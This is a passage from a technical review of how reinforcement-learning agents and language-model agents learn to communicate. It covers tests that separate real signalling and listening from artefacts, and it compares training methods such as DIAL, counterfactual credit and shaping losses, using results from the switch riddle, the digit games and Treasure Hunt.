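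By the formula, a listener that ignores messages has an influence score of 0, but Lowe and colleagues report minimum scores of 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303 for the three sizes of game. These are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of available messages. The extra amount would appear if the calculation gave all messages equal weight and divided by *p*(*m*) once too often inside the logarithm. Whatever the cause, only the excess over the minimum reflects influence. That excess averaged 0.022, 0.005 and less than 0.001, so the average score of 1.408 in the smallest games indicates very little influence, though it could be mistaken for a high score. Scores were within 2% of the minimum in 89.3% of 2×2 games and 99.9% of 8×8 games.

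Finally, all three measures cover only one step, so they can miss an announcement that affects actions several moves later or a code that needs several symbols to express one idea. Averages over time can also hide brief moments of communication. Among agents that Jaques and colleagues trained with a reward for influencing others, influence was above average in fewer than 10% of time steps, and messages were strongly linked to listeners' actions only in those steps.

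### A sequence of tests

No single measure is enough, but four comparisons can rule out most false signals.

| Test | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Do agents that train with a channel earn more than agents that train without one? | The channel helps, though perhaps only as extra network capacity | Messages are useless, or habits work just as well |
| Does reward fall if random symbols replace the messages throughout training? | The agents gain from what the messages contain | The contents bring no measurable gain, and speaker consistency that remains has another cause |
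| Does the listener's behaviour change if only the message changes? | It reacts to messages, whether or not this helps | It ignores them in that situation |
| Does speaker consistency survive separate networks? | Shared layers are not the whole cause | Shared layers probably produced it |

To test whether messages improve reward, Lowe and colleagues recommend training agents from scratch with and without a communication channel. Deleting the messages from trained agents takes less computation, but the agents may then fail because the input is unfamiliar, even if the messages contained nothing useful. *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (2021) compares rewards with and without a channel for agents that learn messages from task reward alone. Adding the channel changed their average reward by 0.017 in an image task and by −0.030 in a second task, both smaller than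 their margins of error.

Scrambling messages during training is a better control than removing the channel because it doesn't change the network's size or the format of its inputs. Comparing the two controls also gives an estimate of the effect of the extra capacity that Lazaridou and Baroni warn about. If agents with scrambled messages get as much reward as agents with real ones, and both get more than agents without a channel, the gain came from the architecture.

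The intervention test, which replaces the message the listener receives, needs no retraining. The choice of replacement matters because the listener is familiar with real messages from other situations but may not have seen a blank. Inspecting the network's weights can rule out listening if all the weights on the message inputs are zero, but nonzero weights don't show that the agent is listening. Lowe and colleagues found that agents that hardly reacted to messages had weights on the message inputs about as large as those on the reward tables.

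Using separate networks for actions and messages changes how the agents learn as well as what their messages reveal, so a lack of signalling in that setup doesn't prove that messages were useless in the original network. Separating the networks is most informative as a test when speaker consistency has already persisted after messages were scrambled.

By these standards, the evidence from Hill and colleagues is incomplete. Setting the trained agents' messages to 0 also lowered the success rate only slightly, from 31.89% to 30.26%, in the version of the task with limited vision, where messages ought to matter most. A 0 has the advantage of being a familiar input, but agents would often have received it anyway, so the test often left the message unchanged. Training with scrambled bits would show whether the channel gave agents any benefit they could not have obtained without it.

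### How measurement changed in 2025 and 2026

*Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the value of communication as a matter of debate and tests its trained agents by replacing their messages with random ones and, separately, with zeros. Performance dropped significantly in both cases. Using two replacements makes it less likely that one odd input caused the drop. The agents had trained with working messages, so the drop shows that they had come to depend on them, but agents trained without a channel might have found another way to do as well.

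*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) runs a fuller set of tests for learned symbols on 10,000 fresh episodes with training switched off. One test calculates whether messages still depend on the context when the speaker's own state is held constant, which guards against the kind of shared cause that makes speaker consistency misleading. Other tests change the speaker's state and record whether its usual message changes, or replace incoming messages with a symbol for silence. A control mixes agents from different pairs. If a pair has developed its own code, its messages should be of little use to an agent from another pair, but any benefit from merely receiving input would remain.

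*Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) provides the clearest recent test of messages about intentions. Its agents have to find paths without getting in one another's way, and they revise their intended actions over several rounds of messages before moving. In one condition, each agent kept revising its own intention, but its neighbours received only the first version in every round. Performance fell to about the level of agents that received no intentions. Success also dropped when the researchers shuffled complete messages between agents. The neighbours were therefore using up-to-date intentions from the right agents. However, the designers had built a place for the intention into each message, so the result does not show that agents would invent such messages on their own.

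In *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), Liu is cautious about what any one test can establish and measures several properties of trained agents separately. Rules extracted from independently trained agents overlapped substantially, but the agents chose the same action in new situations only 51.4% of the time, no better than chance. This resembles the gap between signalling and listening. Liu also uses an intervention to test whether symbols affect behaviour, but claims that result only for one specially designed task.

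Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, adapt positive signalling, positive listening and causal influence to language models that pass each other internal numerical states instead of text. They compare the real message with no message, a message about a different problem, and a message the listener generates for itself.

On a set of school mathematics problems, a small model's accuracy was 1.00 percentage point lower with messages than without. Messages about the wrong problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, so the model did 5.17 points better when the messages were about the right problem. It was using the contents, but receiving any message at all reduced its accuracy by slightly more than the contents raised it. Reward comparisons can therefore hide real listening as well as suggest listening that isn't there. On harder problems, the same model gained 15.00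 points from messages, but 8.33 points of this gain remained when the messages were about another problem. These figures come from 100 and 60 problems, so the exact split between the effect of a message's contents and the effect of its presence is uncertain.

Having the listener generate its own messages tests whether a second agent is needed. On the school problems, these messages worked about as well as the speaker's.

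Experiments now commonly compare real messages with mismatched ones. *Draft-KV* (2026) uses this comparison to separate the value of a message's contents from the value of the whole system. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) adds random messages with the same average and spread as real ones, so that an unusual size can't explain the listener's reaction. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) uses as its baseline a listener that may revise its answer without receiving a message, because an agent may improve its answer simply by getting a second attempt.

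Irrelevant text can also change what a language model does. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) replayed decisions from repeated games and changed only the latest message. One model's expected rate of switching between actions was 12.94 percentage points lower with the partner's real message than with no message. The rate was 7.39 points lower with unrelated text, but 8.19 points higher when they presented the same text as the partner's message. In a second model, real messages and unrelated text had nearly the same effect. All of these reactions would count as listening under the original definition of positive listening, which compares how an agent acts with a message and with a blank one.

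## Experiments that compare ways of training the message policy

The agents in Lowe and colleagues' matrix games had little useful information to share, and their interests overlapped only partly. A fairer test of a training method is a task in which all agents earn the same reward and each knows something the others need. If agents learn to communicate in such a task under one method but not under another, the task did not cause the failure.

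### Reward or the listener's gradient

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) compares two methods on tasks of this kind. In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), a message is another action. Each agent has a network with a memory, which takes in its observation, the messages it has just received and its own last choices. The network estimates the future reward separately for each possible action and each possible message. The agent picks the options with the highest estimates 95% of the time and picks at random otherwise. Training moves the estimates for the chosen action and message towards the reward that followed. Q-learning with neural networks usually trains repeatedly on stored experience, but Foerster and colleagues did not do this, because experience with a partner that has since changed can be misleading.

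Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) trains actions in the same way but messages differently. During training, the speaker's message is a real number *m*. The channel adds random noise to *m*, squashes it to between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, and feeds it into the listener's network. When the reward arrives, the training program computes the listener's error and traces it back through the listener's network and the channel to *m*, and then to the speaker's weights. After training, the channel carries a single bit, which is 1 if *m* is positive and 0 otherwise.

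The noise prepares the agents for this change. Without it, a speaker might use 0.5 for one fact and 1.0 for another. In training, the channel would turn these into 0.62 and 0.73, which a listener can tell apart. After training, both would become 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 hides such small differences, so the speaker has to move its values far apart. Foerster and colleagues found that training did not succeed without noise.

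### The switch riddle and the image games

In the switch riddle, a warden keeps several prisoners in separate cells and each day takes one, chosen at random, to a room with a light switch. That prisoner can see the switch, set it, and announce that everyone has visited the room. The team receives a reward of 1 for a correct announcement, -1 for a wrong one, and 0 if no one makes an announcement. The switch carries a one-bit message to the next visitor. With four prisoners and a limit of ten days, each agent has 4^88,572 possible policies.

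With three prisoners, RIAL and DIAL both found an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes, whether the agents had separate networks or shared one. With four, DIAL with a shared network did best. DIAL with separate networks did about as well as RIAL with a shared one, and RIAL with separate networks did no better than agents that had no switch to signal with. Passing gradients between agents, as DIAL does, therefore helped, and so did sharing a network. Sharing probably helped because agents with the same weights don't have to agree on a code from different starting points.

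An earlier paper on the riddle, *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks* (2016), found that communication began after about 3,500 episodes, when the agents' reward rose above that of agents with a disabled switch. One would expect a long flat stretch followed by a rise if signals grow exponentially from a very weak start.

The image games use handwritten digits. In one, two agents each see a digit, send each other four one-bit messages, and then have to name the other's digit. Four bits can distinguish sixteen possibilities, enough for ten digits, but the reward comes only at the end. DIAL learned a binary code for the digits, while RIAL failed to learn.

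In the other game, the digits are red or green, and each agent can send only one bit. Under the game's reward formula, a pair earns 4 on average if both agents report whether their digit is odd or even, 2 if both report its colour, and 0 without communication. DIAL again did far better than RIAL, which switched back and forth between inferior codes.

### Why the gradient gives better credit

Foerster and colleagues use a smaller problem to explain RIAL's difficulty. The speaker sees one random bit and the listener sees another. The listener's action earns 1 or −1, depending on both bits. Until the listener uses the message, 1 and −1 are equally common whatever the speaker sends, so the average credit for every message is zero.

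The gradient does not cancel in this way. Suppose the speaker's bit is 0 and the listener always predicts a reward of about 0. In one round the reward is 1, and raising *m* by one unit would have raised the listener's prediction by 0.1. In another round the reward is −1, and raising *m* by one unit would have lowered the prediction by 0.05. Both errors raise *m*. When the speaker's bit is 1, the rewards swap, and both errors lower *m*. The values of *m* for the two bits therefore move apart, although the average reward is still zero.

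This works only if the listener's predictions already depend on *m*, and in ways that vary with the situation. If they don't depend on *m* at all, the speaker receives no gradient, so DIAL does not eliminate the joint exploration problem. But random initial weights nearly always create some dependence, and the speaker can learn from it before messages affect the listener's *actions*.

DIAL needs the listener's weights and errors, which a separately owned partner would be unlikely to share. Foerster and colleagues argue that many teams, such as robots in a simulator, can train together before they work apart. That is a fair defence of DIAL as an engineering method, but joint training limits what the result can tell us about independent learners, because the two agents train as one network connected by a limited message channel. The gradient also trains the speaker to reduce the listener's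 error, which benefits the speaker only if both agents have the same goal.

### Reward alone on clean and noisy channels

Agents can learn to communicate from reward alone, despite RIAL's failures in 2016. In *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, Vital, Sardinha and Melo (2025) trained a speaker and a listener independently, with the result of each game as their only feedback. The speaker describes a photograph in ten symbols from a vocabulary of twenty, and the listener has to find it among up to 1,024 candidates. On new photographs, the listener was right 99% of the time.

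Learning was easier here than in the 2016 games for several reasons. The agents had fixed roles, a pretrained network extracted features from the images, and a training term discouraged the speaker from changing its policy abruptly. The listener only had to choose a picture. Still, the agents developed a good code without passing any gradient between them. A version in which the listener learned from the correct answer after each game improved faster but ended with lower accuracy.

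Vital and colleagues also trained agents on a channel that hid each symbol with a probability of 50%. These agents found the right photograph 82% of the time on that channel, compared with 11% for agents trained without noise. Both groups scored 99% on a clean channel. The speakers trained with noise had learned to spread the information over several symbols, so the listener could often identify the photograph from the symbols that arrived.

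This robustness came without a lower score on the clean channel only when training was demanding enough. Agents trained with just 16 candidates later scored 55% on the clean channel if their training had included noise and 67% if it hadn't.

### Shared critics and counterfactual credit

Some training methods fall between using reward alone and passing a gradient through the channel. One uses a *shared critic*, a network that estimates future reward from what all the agents observe and do. The agents need the critic only during training, and each policy still receives only its own inputs.

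A critic can also provide *counterfactual credit*, which compares the expected return from the message an agent sent with the return from the messages it might have sent instead. Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Communicate Using Counterfactual Reasoning*, built a method on this idea. With one speaker and one listener, the value of a message *m* is

*Q*(*m*) = Σ *π*(*a* | *m*) *Q*(*a*)

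where *Q*(*a*) is the critic's estimate of the return if the listener takes action *a*, and *π*(*a* | *m*) is the probability that it does so after receiving *m*. The credit for *m* is

*A*(*m*) = *Q*(*m*) − Σ *π*(*m*′) *Q*(*m*′)

where *π*(*m*′) is the speaker's own probability of sending *m*′. (The full method also counts a message's effect on later messages.)

Suppose the listener earns a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right. It goes left 70% of the time after message 0 and 40% of the time after message 1, so the messages have expected rewards of 0.7 and 0.4. If the speaker sends message 0 with a probability of 60%, its average expected reward is 0.58. The credit for each message is its expected reward minus this average, which is +0.12 for message 0 and −0.18 for message 1. If the speaker sends message 0 and the listener happens to go right, learning from the reward alone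 would discourage message 0. Counterfactual credit would still encourage it, because the calculation uses the listener's action probabilities rather than the action it took.

The method also copes better with a changing listener because it calculates *Q*(*m*) from the listener's current policy, whereas an estimate learned from past rounds would lag behind. But if the listener goes left 55% of the time after either message, both messages get zero credit. Vanneste and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add an optional shaping loss that encourages listeners to react when a bit of the message changes.

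The experiments tested the method in four tasks where agents must reach a landmark that only another agent can identify. The table gives the average reward at the end of training, and values closer to zero are better. MADDPG and COMA are earlier methods with shared critics. COMA already used counterfactual credit assignment, but for actions rather than messages.

| Task | Counterfactual messages | Counterfactual messages and shaping loss | COMA | MADDPG |
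|---|---|---|---|---|
| One speaker, one listener | −13.95 | −14.10 | −28.17 | −25.19 |
| Two agents that both speak and move | −14.39 | −14.56 | −56.03 | −37.80 |
| One speaker, three listeners | −21.18 | −14.01 | −30.51 | −37.62 |
| A third agent relays the message | −33.74 | −23.94 | −33.79 | −34.21 |

A shared critic alone was not enough. Better credit for messages accounts for all of the improvement in the two simplest tasks but none in the relay task, where only the shaping loss helped. Joint exploration is harder in the relay task because the relay agent gets useful credit only if the final listener reacts, and the first speaker gets it only if both of the other agents react.

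The comparison with COMA is slightly uneven because COMA treated each combination of one of five moves and one of four messages as a single choice. It therefore had twenty options to explore, while the new method chose separately from five moves and four messages. Vanneste and colleagues also left out the best and worst of the five runs for each method, which hides some of the variation.

Like DIAL, the method requires access to the other agents' policies. In its exact form, it also considers every combination of the listeners' actions, or 15,625 combinations for six listeners with five actions each. A sampling version earned nearly the same rewards in these tasks with much less computation. The amount of computation also matters for language models, because their messages are long. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) recommends counterfactual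 credit to stop agents from free-riding on their partners' work, but replaces full alternative answers with baselines that take less computation.

### Sending an imagined future

In *Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Park and Sung, 2021), agents share their intentions, whereas all the speakers above report facts. At each step, an agent predicts what the others will do and what it will observe next, then uses its own policy to choose an action for that imagined situation. It repeats this to build a path of five steps, the current one and four imagined ones. An attention module learns how much weight to give each step and compresses the path into a message of three or five numbers. The module learns from the other agents' gradients, as in DIAL.

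Kim and colleagues tested a method in which agents share imagined paths against MADDPG without messages, a version of DIAL and two other methods with learned messages, using ten runs for each. In one task, predators have to catch prey scattered over a map. With two or three predators, the methods that encode past and current observations beat MADDPG. With four predators that had to hunt in pairs, those methods brought no benefit, but sharing imagined paths did.

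The predator task is the best evidence that intentions were useful, because every predator can see where all the others are and has no private information to report. In one episode, two predators planned to go left. After they exchanged messages, one kept its plan and the other headed for prey near the centre. The method also did well in a traffic task, but there each driver has a route that the others can't see, so an imagined path also reveals private information.

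Further comparisons tested which parts of the method mattered:

- Agents that imagined a future but kept it to themselves did worse than agents that sent it, so foresight alone does not explain the gain.
- Agents that sent their raw observation and action did about as well as agents without messages.
- When a plain average replaced the learned weights, four predators learned faster than with MADDPG but ended at a similar level.
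- Paths of three, five and seven steps all beat the baseline, though training was slower with seven.

About a third of the learned weight went to the current step and the rest to the imagined steps. However, the designers built the intention into the message, so the agents didn't have to learn that sharing a plan was useful.

An announced plan can also go out of date immediately. If two agents both announce "left", both may then switch to the right. *Multi-Agent Intention Sharing via Leader-Follower Forest* (2021) calls this mismatch between plan and action "message deceiving", although no agent means to deceive. It lets only one agent in each pair, the follower, see the other's plan, so the leader has no reason to revise what it announced. *IntNet* (2026), a method for cooperative driving, uses two rounds of messages, one for current observations and information about policies, and one for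 predicted intentions.

### Finding the channel before using it

*Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that must find the communication channel, which was available from the start in the experiments described so far. A speaker and a listener are in separate rooms. The listener must leave by one of two exits, and only the speaker knows which is right. The speaker can send "hint up" or "hint down", but a hint arrives only if both agents are standing in working phone booths. The reward is 1 for the right exit and −0.5 for the wrong one, so a listener that guesses averages 0.25.

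Going to a booth earns nothing in itself. Lo and colleagues therefore gave the agents another reason to go, based on the mutual information *I* between the speaker's action and the listener's next observation. It is zero wherever the speaker's actions can't affect what the listener observes. They added it both to the reward and to the training loss:

new reward = task reward + *βI*

new loss = usual loss − *κI*

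where *β* and *κ* set the strength of each term. The reward term draws agents to the booths, but it is the same whichever action the speaker takes once it is there. The loss term makes the speaker favour the actions that actually send something.

During this search, the agents use a learning rule that treats other agents' past actions as if they were random, so neither hint comes to mean anything. They then switch to DIAL and agree on a code.

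Agents trained this way reached the booth by the shortest route and later did much better than guessing. Every other method stayed at 0.25, including two with centralised training and one that rewarded speakers for influencing listeners. When Lo and colleagues removed either the mutual-information terms or DIAL, the agents did no better than guessing. A better gradient therefore doesn't help until agents reach a place where messages get through. The search needs a simulator that can calculate how each possible action would change the listener's observation.

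Rewarding mutual information has an advantage over giving a fixed bonus for visiting a booth. In a maze where the nearby booth lost some messages and a more distant one was reliable, agents with the fixed bonus went to the nearby booth, while agents with the mutual-information reward mostly chose the reliable one.

### Codes that work with only one partner

By 2025, agents could learn to move and signal from reward alone, without a shared network, critic or gradient. *From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) puts two agents on a five-by-five grid with two items. Each agent sees the score of only one item, and both must pick up the higher-scoring item at the same time. They can't see each other, but each can send one of four symbols per step.

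In difficult episodes, where both items had high scores, agents with messages succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 40% for agents trained without them. But training took a lot of compute. In a related game about the order in which items appeared, agents began to converge only after about a billion steps.

Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues then paired each agent with a copy of itself.

| Training | Success with training partners | Success with a copy of itself |
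|---|---|---|
| Two agents, always paired with each other | 98.7% | 6.5% |
| Two agents, also paired with copies of themselves | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Three agents, paired with one another | 97.7% | 94.4% |

Each agent had learned one code for speaking and another for listening, as did the much simpler learners studied by Kondylidis and colleagues. Having agents practice with copies of themselves prevents this split, and so does adding a third agent. Agents that share one network, as in some of the 2016 experiments, in effect always talk to copies of themselves.

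Even then, a code may not work with new partners. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues arranged fifteen agents in a ring, where each trained only with its two neighbours and copies of itself. When they paired agents that had not trained together, success declined with distance around the ring. Agents from separate runs have even less in common, because each run develops its own code. If a code pairs four symbols one-to-one with four meanings, two runs will agree on all of them by chance one time in 24.

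In *Learning Translations*, Cope and McBurney (2024) first had an agent learn the task and a code in its own group. The agent then used recordings of the community it would join to learn to translate between its own code and the community's. This method needed fewer recordings than imitating the community directly, and it worked better when the recordings covered only part of the task.

Other researchers try to make agents' first encounters with unfamiliar partners easier. *Drawing with Strangers* (2026) finds that agents from larger training populations understand unfamiliar groups' sketches better. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) encourage agents to attend to the same conspicuous objects. Strangers can see those objects too, so the agents rely less on arbitrary conventions, and they coordinated better with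 unknown partners.

### Training one policy at a time

An obvious alternative to joint training is to freeze one policy while the other learns, and then swap.

The Lewis game illustrates what this could achieve. Suppose there are two equally likely states and a frozen speaker follows a code 52% of the time. The listener gains a little by following the code too, and will eventually do so every time. If the listener is then frozen, the speaker has a strong incentive to follow the code every time as well.

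When one state occurs 90% of the time, the result depends on which agent trains first while the other is frozen. If the listener trains first, with a speaker that is 80% accurate, it learns to ignore the speaker's messages. The speaker then can't learn, because its messages don't affect its reward. If the speaker trains first, accurate messages increase its reward in both states, even if the listener responds to them only slightly. The speaker can then become fully accurate, though slowly, and the listener can get more reward by following its messages. Freezing one agent keeps its behavior from changing while the other learns, but it can also cause a listener that ignores messages early on to ignore them permanently.

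Recent experiments on staged training mostly use agents that already share a language. *rSIM* (2025) trains one language model to plan and another to reason. Updating both equally at the same time led to conflicting updates and miscoordination, and made it unclear which model deserved credit. *rSIM* therefore gives the planner more weight in the first stage and the reasoner more in the second, without completely freezing either.

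*MetaAgent-X* (2026) alternates between training a designer, which sets up a system of agents, and an executor, which carries out the work. Training only the executor brought quick gains that soon levelled off, and training only the designer helped little. With alternation, reward stayed fairly flat in the designer's phases and rose sharply in the executor's. A plausible reason is that better designs raise reward only once the executor has learned to use them, much as better signals help only once another agent responds to them.

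*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) uses a curriculum that divides the task rather than the agents. Agents practise acquiring, communicating and using information separately before they have to do all three. However, the training improves the models' prompts without changing their weights.

*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) gives the clearest example of freezing, though its control task has no message channel. The agents take turns learning, switching every 20,000 steps, and the other agent is frozen so that the learner has a stable partner. The paper warns that an agent can overfit to its frozen partner and recommends ending each phase before the agent has fully adapted. For symbols that start without meaning, a direct test would train the same agents on the same task in three ways (jointly, speaker first,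 and listener first) and then pair them with partners they hadn't trained with.

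## Experiments that reward speaking and listening directly

Freezing one agent doesn't help a speaker whose listener ignores it. Eccles and colleagues kept both agents learning and gave each a *shaping loss*, an extra training term that encourages a particular behaviour in addition to the task reward. The speaker's loss encourages it to send different messages in different situations, even if nobody is listening, and the listener's encourages it to react to messages, even if they don't mean anything yet. Each agent can then start learning its part before the other has learned to communicate.

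### A loss for the speaker

An obvious goal for the speaker is to maximise the mutual information between its message and everything it has observed so far. This mutual information equals the entropy of its messages over all situations minus their average entropy within a single situation. A speaker that always sends the same symbol scores zero because both entropies are zero, and one that picks symbols at random scores zero because the two entropies are equal. A speaker scores highest when it uses all its symbols equally often but always sends the same one in a given situation.

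Training on mutual information led to poor solutions, and Eccles and colleagues suspect two reasons. First, the slope of the entropy is infinite at a policy with no randomness within a situation, which gradient methods handle badly. Second, good policies are separated by policies that score worse. Suppose a speaker sends X in some situation 99% of the time but Y would be better. To switch gradually, it has to pass through a point where its two most likely symbols have equal probability, and the entropy there is at least ln 2, or 0.69. Maximising mutual information penalises that entropy, so the speaker tends to keep its current code, even if that code uses the same symbol for two situations.

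Their loss aims for a moderate amount of randomness instead:

−*H*(all) + *λ*(*H*(one) − *T*)²

Here *H*(all) is the entropy of the messages over a batch of episodes, *H*(one) is the entropy within one situation, *T* is the target for *H*(one), and *λ* sets how strictly the target applies. In a task with 20 symbols, *T* was 1.0. A speaker meets this target if, for example, it sends one symbol 82% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over the other 19. Because 1.0 is above 0.69, the entropy of an even split between two symbols, the speaker can change its favourite symbol without moving away from the target. The exact value of *T* made little difference, and Eccles and colleagues typically used about half the maximum entropy.

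### A loss for the listener

The training program runs the listener's network twice at each step, once with the real messages and once with zeros in place of every message since the episode began. It trains the blank run to predict the action probabilities of the real run, so the blank run comes to approximate the listener's average behaviour when the messages are unknown. The loss then favours a large distance between the two:

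Σ |*π*(*a* | messages) − *π*(*a* | blanks)|

Suppose the listener can go left or right. If it goes left 70% of the time after the messages it received and 50% of the time on average, the distance is 0.4. This distance is close to the causal influence of communication, which Lowe and colleagues used to measure listening, but here it is a training goal.

Results were worse when Eccles and colleagues did not train the network on the blank run, probably because its response to blanks was then arbitrary. Blanking only the latest message did not improve results, perhaps because the listener's memory still held earlier messages with the same content.

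Neither loss favours useful messages. Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that most policies satisfying the losses earn little reward, and that most ways of reacting to messages do harm while the speaker's code is poor. They intend the losses only to get the agents using the channel, so that the task reward can then improve the code.

### Digit sums and hidden treasure

In the first test, the speaker and the listener each see a different handwritten digit. The speaker sends one of 20 symbols, and the listener has to name the sum of the two digits. Both get a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise.

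In *Treasure Hunt*, two agents move through tunnels on a grid for 500 steps, and each sees only the five-by-five square around it. Four vertical tunnels lead down from a horizontal one, and one of them has treasure at the bottom. One agent, the finder, moves along a separate tunnel underneath, where it can see the treasure but not reach it. The other, the collector, can reach the treasure but without help would have to search the tunnels one by one. Each agent sends one of five symbols per step. When the collector picks up the treasure, both earn 1 and new treasure appears in a random tunnel.

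The table shows the results of 50 runs per setting. A run counts as having useful communication if its final reward was above 0.2 in the digit task or above 13 in Treasure Hunt. The highest reward in 50 Treasure Hunt runs without a channel was 13.

| Shaping | Digit task: useful communication | Digit task: reward in those runs | Treasure Hunt: useful communication | Treasure Hunt: reward in all runs |
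|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 28% | 12.45 |
| Listening loss | 88% | 0.92 | 64% | 13.94 |
| Signalling loss | 98% | 0.99 | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both | 100% | 0.98 | 94% | 15.14 |

The digit task looks easy, so the complete failure without shaping is surprising. One likely reason is that a listener can always answer 9, the most common sum, and earn 0.1 on average, which is the most any listener can earn without communication. Such a listener has no incentive to learn to read its own digit, and until it does, a message about the other digit is of little use. A badly chosen entropy bonus is a less likely cause, since Eccles and colleagues tried values from 0 to 0.3 for both policies and none helped.

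They also measured how much each agent could gain from the channel at different points in training. The listener's potential gain is the best possible reward given the speaker's current messages, minus the best possible reward without messages. If the messages revealed only whether the speaker's digit was odd or even, a perfect listener would be right 20% of the time instead of 10%, a gain of 0.1. The speaker's potential gain is the reward from the best choice of messages, given the listener's current responses, minus the reward from random messages.

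Without shaping, both potential gains stayed low throughout. With the listening loss, the speaker's potential gain rose first and the listener's followed, while with the signalling loss, the listener's potential gain rose first. These results are the best evidence that the losses ease the joint exploration problem, because each loss creates the incentive that the other agent was missing.

### Codes that help but could be better

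Among the Treasure Hunt runs where agents communicated, the average reward ranged only from 14.67 without shaping to 15.41 with both losses. Shaping mainly affected how often agents began to communicate and had a smaller effect on how good their codes were.

Five symbols are enough to name four tunnels, but many agents learned codes that did not distinguish all four. In the median-reward run among those with both losses, the finder went to the rightmost tunnel and spent the rest of the episode reporting whether it held treasure, so the collector had to search the other three. When the finder sent its symbol for treasure, the treasure was in that tunnel about 75% of the time. The best run had a richer code, but its clearest symbol identified one tunnel only 56% of the time. The agents had moved beyond babbling but learned only partial codes, much as learners in larger Lewis games do.

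To test whether the collector followed the messages, Eccles and colleagues took over the channel after 100 steps and kept sending the symbol most strongly linked to one tunnel. In the median run, the collector then took an average of 36 steps to get near the bottom of that tunnel, compared with 101 when they did not interfere. In the best run, it took 41 steps instead of 85. They stopped counting just before the treasure would have come into view, so the collector can't have been reacting to seeing it.

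### Rewarding the speaker for influence

An alternative is to reward the speaker whenever its messages change what others do. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the causal influence of communication as this reward, calculated for the message the speaker actually sent. Suppose the speaker sends X and Y equally often and has just sent X. The listener now goes left with a probability of 90%, but it would have done so with a probability of 10% after Y, so its average over the two messages is 50%. The speaker's reward is

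0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37

Jaques and colleagues also used the influence reward for ordinary actions. In a simple test, one agent could free another from a box or keep eating apples. It opened the box in 88% of episodes with the reward and never without it. The most influential action was helpful here, but they accept that an agent could also influence others in harmful ways.

The main experiments use two games in which five agents collect apples for themselves. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while cleaning. In *Harvest*, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so greedy picking destroys the supply. Each agent has an incentive to leave the cleaning or the restraint to others, although all would do better if everyone cooperated.

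In the version with messages, each agent sends a symbol at every step, and the others receive it one step later. The influence reward trains only the message policy, while the action policy learns from the game's own reward. For most of training in both games, these agents collected more in total than agents whose message policy learned only from the game's reward. In Cleanup, the best setting gave the message policy no game reward at all. (For Harvest, the researchers left out runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because having one picker fewer inflates the group's total.)

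Jaques and colleagues argue that influential messages must be useful, because a listener trained only on its own reward will ignore messages that don't help it. As evidence, they report that agents more influenced by others also earned more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But they calculated these correlations across runs with different training settings, and settings that train agents well could make them both more responsive and more successful. They also note that a speaker that lies would lose influence in repeated encounters, but might not in one-off encounters.

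### Why influence was not enough in the cooperative tasks

Eccles and colleagues tried the influence reward in their own tasks. It produced no useful communication in any of 50 runs of the digit task and no significant improvement in Treasure Hunt.

If the listener ignores every message, the speaker's influence reward is zero whatever it sends. The joint exploration problem therefore remains, and in the digit task the speaker never seemed to gain any influence. Even with a responsive listener, the reward would not depend on what the speaker knows. If the listener answered each symbol differently, the speaker could earn a high reward by sending symbols at random, and the listener would learn nothing about the digit. The signalling loss avoids this by directly linking messages to observations.

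The apple games differ from these tasks in several ways, and the experiments can't show which difference matters. In the apple games, the message policy shares layers with the action policy, so messages may carry some information by accident, as in the matrix games of Lowe and colleagues. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Treasure Hunt agents also have shared layers.

Another possible reason is that messages can help in Cleanup without conveying private information. Five agents have to divide cleaning and picking among themselves, and even an arbitrary signal could help them take turns, as a traffic light does for drivers. In the digit task, only information about the speaker's digit is useful. However, Jaques and colleagues found that symbols predicted the speaker's own actions better with the influence reward than without it. Both groups had shared layers, so the architecture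 alone doesn't explain the difference.

### Speakers that repeat themselves

A listener can learn little from a speaker that describes the same situation differently each time. Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018), in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, studied this problem on a five-by-five grid. The listener has to collect, paint or deliver a certain number of blocks of a certain colour. Only the speaker sees the goal, which it describes once, at the start, in up to 20 symbols. An untrained speaker's descriptions vary a lot, and the listener rarely completes a long task by chance.

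Bogin and colleagues changed how the speaker chooses its message. Its network represents goals and messages as points in the same space. It builds a message one symbol at a time, each time choosing the symbol that brings the message closest to the goal. There is no random draw, so the speaker repeats itself from the start of training, apart from changes due to learning. After a success, training moves the message closer to the goal, and after a failure it moves it further away. (This is different from the measure called speaker consistency.)

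The table compares this speaker with one trained with an ordinary policy-gradient method and one that uses a fixed random string for each goal. All the agents had already practised the tasks alone.

| Task | Ordinary training | Fixed random strings | Consistent speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect one block, 3 colours | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Collect one to three blocks, 8 colours | 26% | 100% | 100% |
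| Collect or paint one to three blocks, 3 colours | 13% | 35% | 95% |
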